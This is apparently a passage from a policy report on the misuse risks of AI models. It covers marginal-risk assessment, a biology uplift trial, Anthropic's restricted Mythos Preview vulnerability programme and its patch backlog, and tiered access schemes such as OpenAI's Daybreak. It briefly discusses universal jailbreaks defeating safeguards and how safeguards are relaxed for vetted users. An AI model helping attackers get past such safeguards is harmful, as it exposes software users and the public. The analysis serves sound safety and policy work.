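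Reducing the number of would-be destroyers may achieve little unless very few remain. Bostrom and van der Merwe point out in *How vulnerable is the world?* that halving their number would not halve the risk. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996 per cent. With 500 it is still 99.3 per cent, and it falls below 10 per cent only when about ten are left.

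Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that many people say it is becoming easier for small groups to do great damage, but he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worried that rare and extreme cases make a poor basis for policy. Hanson's request for data is fair, but data on past attacks would give little warning of a technology that suddenly made mass killing easy.

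For AI, Bostrom's argument is best read as conditional. If a model could enable an ordinary person to build a weapon that kills millions, it would be unsafe to give to everyone, however much good other customers did with it. A model that only explains textbook biology does not meet that condition, because its user still needs a laboratory, materials and skill. As one remedy, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it, which is similar to hosted access. He also describes technologies that give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, a danger that limiting who has the technology does not reduce.

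### Added risk, compared with what?

A person with bad intentions already has search engines, textbooks and older software. The harm that matters for a release decision is therefore the harm the release adds, known as marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing it. The steps are meant for open-weight models but also work for hosted ones. The paper applies them to two examples, with quite different results.

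| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws automatically | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
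| 3. Describe existing defences | Organisations layer their security and pay people to report flaws | Platforms take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open-weight model | Non-experts can easily make images of a specific person, and have harmed real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can use the same models, and know their own systems better | Nobody can recall the models, though platforms can act against the images |
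| 6. State the uncertainties | Defenders must invest in the tools and keep better access to them than attackers have | Safeguards on future models will not affect those already in circulation |
| Judgment in February 2024 | Low added risk | Considerable added risk |

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. For instance, showing that a model gives accurate information about pandemic viruses does not show any added risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. They also advised checking how well a hosted model's safeguards work before assuming that it is safer than an open-weight one.

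The method, as they acknowledge, does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm may follow later.

A more serious objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten successive releases each add 10 per cent to the existing risk, the total grows to 2.6 times its original level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that developers choose different baselines, including one another's models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows the company to justify a deployment by the risk it adds relative to competitors.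 If every company reasons this way, each can truthfully say that it added little risk while the danger to the public keeps rising.

Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this problem. They thought researchers should ignore the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is the right question for a policy, but it is awkward for a company acting alone, which may lose customers by holding back and prevent nothing if its rivals go ahead. A company can compare its model with rivals' models to estimate what difference its own release will make this month. Judging whether wide access as a whole is making the world more dangerous requires a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet and no AI.

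### A simple model

The following formula is only an illustration, but it shows how these considerations fit together:

added harm = N·p·(1−s)·m·L − D

- N is the number of users.
- p is the chance that a user attempts serious misuse.
- s is the share of attempts that safeguards stop.
- m is the share of successful attacks that would have been impossible without the model.
- L is the average loss from a successful attack.
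- D is the harm that defenders prevent by using the model.

The first three terms give the expected number of attempts that get past the safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 attempts serious misuse.

| Who has access | Share of attempts stopped | Expected unblocked attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 vetted users | None | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| A million users | None | 100 | Almost certain |
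| A million users | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| A million users | 99.995% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Even with safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attempts, a million users produce 200 times as many unblocked attempts as the small group. Safeguards for the million would have to stop 99.995 per cent to bring them down to the same level. The real gap may be wider, because the table uses the same p for vetted users as for everyone else, and vetting is meant to lower p.

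Whether one unblocked attempt is tolerable depends on the other terms in the formula. Suppose m is 30 per cent. If a successful attack costs $10 million, as a bad break-in at a company might, the expected added loss is $3 million, and defenders who use the model to prevent one or two such break-ins save more than that. If a successful attack starts a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is $300 billion, and better network security in a million offices is unlikely to prevent that much harm. The same model, with the same users and safeguards, could be worth releasing with its hacking abilities but not with its biological ones. This is a reason to restrict particular functions instead of whole models, if safeguards can separate those functions from the rest.

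The formula counts every unblocked attempt as a success, but most attempts at something difficult fail. For a hard task such as making a virus, the result should also be multiplied by the chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds.

It also wrongly treats its terms as independent. The last column of the table assumes that each user decides alone and that each attempt has a separate chance of getting through, but one person may discover a universal jailbreak and post it online. If safeguards stop all 100 attempts 99 times out of 100 and let all 100 through the other time, the average number that get through is still one. The chance of any attempt getting through is only 1 per cent instead of 63, but when the safeguards fail, there are 100 attackers at once. An average can therefore hide the risk of a rare disaster.

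The terms also affect each other. People who get past safeguards are probably more skilled than those who do not, so they may need the model less but be more likely to succeed. And p may rise after a well-publicised attack, as Bostrom expects it would once somebody had shown how to do it.

Most of the terms are very hard to measure. The provider of a hosted model knows roughly how many accounts it has, but not how many people share them. It can test its safeguards against known attacks (a later section covers how well classifiers do), but it cannot count the attempts it missed. Nobody can measure p directly, because people planning a serious crime hide it and many who ask alarming questions are only curious. L is a guess for any attack that has never happened, and D is mostly attacks that did not happen, which leave few traces. If p is really one in 100,000, all the attempt counts in the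 table fall by a factor of ten. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting deaths or financial losses.

Researchers can study only one term, m, by experiment. They give some people a model, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups do.

### What the evidence says about m

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how much AI helped novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The people judging the results did not know who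 had used AI.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measure RNA. The organisers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so they even had to work out which chemicals to request.

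The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which involved cells, DNA and virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed them. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps across the four tasks after the first, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis not planned in advance, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62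 times.

These figures give a rough estimate of m. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, then about 30 per cent of the successes in the AI group would not have happened without it. The share would be 62 per cent at the top of the range and zero at the bottom. So the trial is evidence against the idea that these models turned novices into virologists, but it is consistent with anything from no effect to a substantial one.

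This uncertainty arises partly because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the central sequence. With only nine successes in total, the trial had just a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its null result provides little reassurance.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals, and novices may not know enough to notice. People who used AI more did not do better at the cell task. Evidently, models that outscore experts on written biology tests can be much less useful to a beginner in a laboratory.

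Applying these findings to current models would be risky. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, more than halfway through the eight weeks, and developers have since released considerably stronger systems. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles participants met. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that frontier models could do.

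The trial also tested only beginners. Someone with a biology degree might gain more because they could spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, as the idea of a Goldilocks zone would suggest. On the other hand, real attackers would face obstacles that the participants did not, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists the lack of better studies of this kind among the most important gaps in research, and notes that one-off tests miss the effect of long-term help.

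For cyberattacks, the evidence on m is weaker. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low based on a review of what was publicly known, but they did not put a number on it. They knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for flaws with an open-weight model, but attackers rarely publish their methods. OpenAI's work with Microsoft against state-backed hackers shows that attackers use hosted models, but not whether those hackers would have failed without them.

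The judgment is also from February 2024. Two years later, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for the general public. That was a company's opinion of its own product, not a measurement of m, but it is a good reason not to rely on an estimate made when models were much weaker. A controlled test should be easier to run for hacking than for biology because it doesn't require a laboratory. Researchers can give people of similar skill the same simulated network, with and without a model.

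Even in 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached their low estimate by assuming that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. Wide access on equal terms does not guarantee that advantage.

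## Does giving defenders early access work?

Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would have better tools. One way to provide them is to let defenders use a new model first, but this helps only if they finish enough repairs before attackers catch up. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It has since published figures that track thousands of software flaws from discovery towards repair, and most of those flaws have not been repaired.

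### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), proposed the adaptation buffer as an alternative to keeping dangerous AI scarce. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep such systems from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner shares their worry that one attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but she doubts that anyone can restrict a given level of AI capability for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls so fast. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking like this, she writes, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

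Toner therefore treats the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as a limited time to prepare, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen this time by delaying open release. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start before the dangerous ability has fully arrived. Much of the preparation does not involve AI. For example, a water company can rework its security, and a government can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

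Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what people might do with the time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or who has it. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, so the criminal has fewer people to write to (avoidance). It can also train staff to recognise such emails (defence), or keep false documents among the real ones so that a successful theft does less damage (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time for such measures, but they do not expect the measures to follow automatically. Governments, for example, took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its harms.

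Toner herself acknowledges that a buffer may be too short if AI improves very quickly, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### What has to happen in time

For a flaw in software, early access works if:

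time to find + confirm + report + fix + install < time until attackers can find and use the flaw

A better model mainly shortens the time it takes to find a flaw. It can also help confirm the flaw and write a fix, but somebody still has to check that the fix does not break anything, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking assumed that defenders fix whatever they find. If they don't, the advantage of finding flaws first can nearly disappear. For example, defenders might find eight of a program's ten flaws, and attackers might later find five of the ten at random. Attackers would then have one usable flaw on average if defenders had already fixed all eight, but 4.5 if they had fixed only one.

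Installing a patch matters because its release also shows attackers where the flaw was. At the launch of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working attacks. A published patch can therefore temporarily increase the danger to people who have not installed it.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting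 to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The software's maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, including some who might not release such a model safely. It still lacked safeguards that would reliably detect and block the most dangerous uses. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the model's hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. That makes it harder to sell the coding ability without the hacking ability.

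Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using it, compared with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse. Its maintainers, many of them volunteers, would receive many of the model's reports.

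Partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme. Critics said this could leave smaller organisations exposed (Computing, *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*). In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers and the public, provided they disclosed flaws responsibly, according to Quartz (2026). This matters a great deal for a restricted programme because organisations without the model can benefit only from what its users share.

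On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries Anthropic wanted to cover better. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said it would gradually shift more of its support from finding vulnerabilities to reporting them, fixing them and installing the patches.

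*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, and says that Anthropic's caution may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt." Both companies did advertise a model by describing how dangerous it was. But OpenAI's outside partners mostly studied what GPT-2 might do, while Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview to repair the software it put at risk.

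### From 6,202 flagged flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It published the first results on 22 May in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. The table shows what happened to those 6,202.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
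|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged them | 6,202 |
| People assessed them | 1,752 |
| Assessors found them to be real | 1,587 |
| Assessors also agreed that they were serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessment. They reproduced each flaw, judged how serious it was and checked whether a fix already existed. Just over 90 per cent of the flaws they examined were real, but only 62 per cent were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. If the unexamined flaws were similar, about 3,900 of the original 6,202 would be real and serious.

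Some of the 530 reports skipped this assessment because maintainers asked for findings without waiting for it. Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked reports, including 175 that the model had rated as serious. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The 75 patches are about 1 per cent of what the model flagged, but 14 per cent of the serious flaws that maintainers had heard about. The 14 per cent figure is fairer to the maintainers, who cannot repair a flaw that nobody has told them about, while the 1 per cent figure is closer to what an attacker with the same model would care about.

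Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who repair open-source software were already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slow cases, and with 455 of the 530 still open, it would be a poor estimate of how long a typical repair takes.

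### Partners repairing their own code

The partners had an easier task, because many of them own the code they scan and employ people to fix it. In the first month, they found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their content, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team considered the model's false alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

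The browser maker Mozilla is the clearest success. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla controls the code, has staff to repair it, and can send updates to users automatically, so every step can be quick.

wolfSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates, which would let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the device. The maintainers fixed the library, but manufacturers that built an old copy into their products still have to send out an update, so the number of patches in the library doesn't measure how many devices are safe.

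In October, Anthropic released much larger figures for the partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning had found another 5,500 by October, and over 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that more than 9,300 patches had been released, roughly one for every 14 flaws, though one patch can fix several.

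Only 33 organisations supplied the partner figures, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger because so few took part. That may be right, but organisations with good results had more reason to answer, and outsiders cannot check flaws that companies find and fix privately. The open-source record is smaller but much easier to examine.

### The ledger five months later

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November. The dashboard covers flaws of every severity, so its figures are higher than those given above for serious flaws.

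| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers produced over 500 patches in a little more than five months, and the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent. But Anthropic sent reports more than six times as fast as patches appeared, so the backlog tripled. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it. They will not have to fix everything, since some reports are false alarms or describe flaws not worth fixing. Even so, a buffer of several months looks short for a backlog of that size.

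Anthropic's explanation that repair is the bottleneck fits much of this. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, so most knew about the problem long before they had a fix. Companies repairing their own code with a less capable, publicly available model went much faster. In May, Anthropic wrote that customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said this was largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a process of private reporting.

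Human review and reporting also delay fixes, before maintainers are involved. Outside firms had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic calls this review the "rate limiting step." The firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, while only 1,862 of their findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or had already been reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are still waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

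Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, without having the firms check them first. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to find the false alarms themselves, which leaves them less time for repairs.

Some organisations have tried to supply more help. On 25 June, about 20 of them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). In August, according to TNW (2026), Anthropic put $35 million in credits into a fund whose purposes include patching live flaws and automating repairs. The November figures came too early to judge either effort properly.

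### Doubts about the data

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches, and thought there was "something fishy about the data." He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also wrote that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding flaws, although the press had assumed it was. A reader replied that Schneier could not know this without the details Anthropic had withheld.

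Some outside evidence suggests that the model was unusually capable. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. That result concerns carrying out attacks more than finding flaws, and Anthropic accepts that public models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Even this weaker form of Schneier's point matters for the buffer, because defenders had no head start on any flaws that attackers could already find with a public model.

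Some secrecy is unavoidable, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic therefore publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters that works like a fingerprint of the full description. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the hash. A match shows that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding afterwards, but it does not show that the flaw was real or important.

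Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has examined these entries several times since June. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and predicted that this would happen more often as unreported findings aged.

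His later review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. It counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September, and calls this a "staggering failure." Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date, 208 more than in September. Repairs therefore appear to have almost stopped by the ledger's count but continued steadily by the dashboard's.

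The lower figure probably misses many repairs. Anthropic keeps a flaw's details out of the ledger until its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after a patch comes out, and updates the ledger in occasional batches. Garrity himself has traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes he found in the ledger. But he is right that Anthropic should reconcile its totals, because outsiders cannot match 412 patches to ledger entries, and those patches are a large part of the claimed success.

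Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer will not fix. The rate is a reasonable measure of whether the model imagines flaws, but a poor measure of how many reports lead to a useful repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published verdicts on 25 of 34 reports from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that the other six were vulnerabilities of low severity. These verdicts show how much checking an unreviewed report can require, although one carefully maintained program is not a fair sample of open-source software.

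### Sixty-three days and ninety

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Glasswing. By convention, someone who finds a software flaw keeps it private for up to 90 days so the maintainer can fix it. If a patch comes sooner, the finder usually publishes the flaw about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day it announced Glasswing, the 90 days would have ended on 6 July, nearly four weeks after Fable 5 came out. For one reported on 22 May, they would have ended on 20 August.

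Fable 5's release did not necessarily give attackers Mythos Preview's abilities before defenders had their 90 days, because the model carried safeguards to limit misuse (a later section covers how they work). Glasswing's partners could use their model far more freely. The 90 days are also the maximum period of secrecy, and many repairs take less time. Still, the comparison shows how soon the buffer came to depend on safeguards. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

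A comparable model without safeguards would end the buffer more completely. In the same announcement, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months (December 2026 to June 2027) and warned that some might release them without safeguards. An attacker could also steal a model's weights or find a flaw without AI. Defenders therefore cannot know their deadline, so they have good reason to repair the most dangerous and widely used software first.

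Anthropic has since shortened its own deadlines, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. After a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before giving full technical details.

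Anthropic no longer expects a privately reported flaw to stay private for months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) explains that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that models can now help write the fix. If attackers are about to find a flaw anyway, publishing it sooner warns the people who are exposed, but otherwise an early deadline reveals it to attackers before the fix is ready.

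The record so far gives reason to worry about the second case. In November, Anthropic was still holding serious reports that had passed the existing 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers 30 more days. Anthropic will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as some critical infrastructure, but users of those systems are also the ones who most need time.

### Attacks prevented, and the untried alternative

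None of these figures measures attacks prevented, which is D in the earlier formula. When a flaw is patched, nobody can tell whether or when a criminal would otherwise have found it. In one case, Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Garrity traced 442 flaws to Anthropic and found known attacks using only two of them. He doubts that the rest were as dangerous as the launch implied. But the count could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws in time, or because victims have not noticed the attacks. It also covers only flaws with published records, and an attacker would be more interested in the thousands that remain secret and unrepaired.

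No one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026. The Claude Security figures suggest that more companies could have repaired their own code, since even a less capable model helped companies produce patches quickly. For open-source volunteers, wider access might mostly have meant more reports, and attackers would have had the model as well. Comparing the organisations that joined in April with those that joined in June would not isolate the effect of early access, because Anthropic chose them for their importance and they run very different software.

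In its June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The expansion brought Glasswing to about 200 partners.

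## Who gets the restricted capabilities, and how are they vetted?

There are far more defenders than places in the access programs, so someone has to choose who gets the restricted tools first. Anthropic chose its first users by invitation. OpenAI lets people apply and gives them more access as they go through more checks. Both companies have to tell defenders from attackers, even though the two groups often ask a model for the same things.

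### Promote, manage or deny

Differential access means choosing who gets an AI capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A developer that considers only the harm a capability could cause will often withhold it from people who could use it safely.

The developer has three options, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

- Promote access: offer the capability to everyone, or push defenders to adopt it with subsidies and early access. This would suit a tool that spots common mistakes in code.
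- Manage access: give it to people who pass checks, then limit and monitor what they do. This might suit a model that writes a working attack to prove that a flaw is real.
- Deny by default: refuse everyone except a few selected defenders. This is for capabilities that would give an ordinary criminal something like the power of a state's hackers.

To decide who gets access, a developer first measures what the model can do, including what other people could build with it. It then picks a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source code, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. It considers how much other people depend on each defender's work and whether the defender can keep a dangerous tool secure. A large cloud company does well on both criteria. A rural water company is important but may have nobody who could run the tool safely, so it may be refused a capability that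 the cloud company receives.

Even the strictest option can help people who never use the model. The developer or a government could use the model to attack a water company's network, with the company's permission, and then give the company a list of weaknesses. Very few people would need access, but the operator's staff and computers would limit how many clients it could serve.

### MAIAM's tiers

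Differential access leaves these decisions to the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes giving them to regulators or a standards body, which would sort AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously. Tier 2, for exploration, offers stronger models to researchers and businesses, who must register and pass identity checks that tighten as the models improve. Tier 3 contains models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations may use, and only for suitable purposes.

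An official would assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure where it is used, and its declared purpose together with the evidence that it is safe. The whole system would go in the highest tier that any one of these factors indicates, so a developer could not put a powerful model in Tier 1 by calling it a homework helper.

Outside officials have less reason than a seller to understate a product's dangers. But assigning one tier to a whole system restricts its harmless uses along with its dangerous ones. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general-purpose model, would belong in Tier 3, so a student could not use it even to check an essay. OpenAI instead lets the public use Astra but withholds some of its help with hacking. This approach gives the public much more at little extra risk if safeguards can reliably separate the withheld help from ordinary uses. Otherwise,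 MAIAM's restriction is easier to defend.

### From an identity check to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may not be theirs. Safeguards that block such requests also hinder honest programmers, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking as well as what they asked.

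Individuals could complete an automated identity check so that the safeguards would interrupt their security work less often. Teams that needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Everyone still had to follow rules against stealing data, making or spreading malicious software, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

OpenAI added more tiers in April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Users in the highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive release. In May, OpenAI put its security work under the name Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called it more open than Anthropic's programme but "still carefully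 gated".

Since August, Daybreak has had two levels. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, and relaxes the safeguards on some general-purpose models. Daybreak Red is for people whose job includes attacking systems with permission, and adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for hacking.

Red members can get far more help with hacking than Blue members. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often several models completed advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login or combining flaws into a single attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue members. In Red, the specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 per cent.

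Blue approval changed almost nothing for this kind of work. The test left out most of the routine defence that OpenAI designed Blue for, so the result doesn't show that Blue is useless. The test is also OpenAI's own, and it measures whether a model responds, not whether the response works.

### Applying for Daybreak

Individuals and organisations apply to Daybreak separately. Under the rules that OpenAI had in place in November 2026, an individual goes through these steps:

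1. The applicant must be at least 18 and pay for an eligible plan.
2. They set up stronger account security, with at least one physical security key, a small device that proves to the website that its owner is signing in. This turns off passwords and codes sent by email or text message.
3. They verify their identity.
4. OpenAI decides. Completing the first three steps does not guarantee approval.

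Individuals can apply only for Blue. Some have Red access as an exception, but there is no way to ask for it.

OpenAI may require an organisation to describe its security skills, the work it wants to do and the account it will use, and to give evidence that it can be trusted. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could improve security for others. Signing a contract or buying a subscription does not guarantee approval. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, applicants must be willing to share extended personally identifying information.

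Red requires a separate approval and stronger verification. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI released on 5 November, requires another approval on top of Red. By default, customers who connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber must do so from networks they have registered, so a stolen key alone would not be enough to use it.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
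| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
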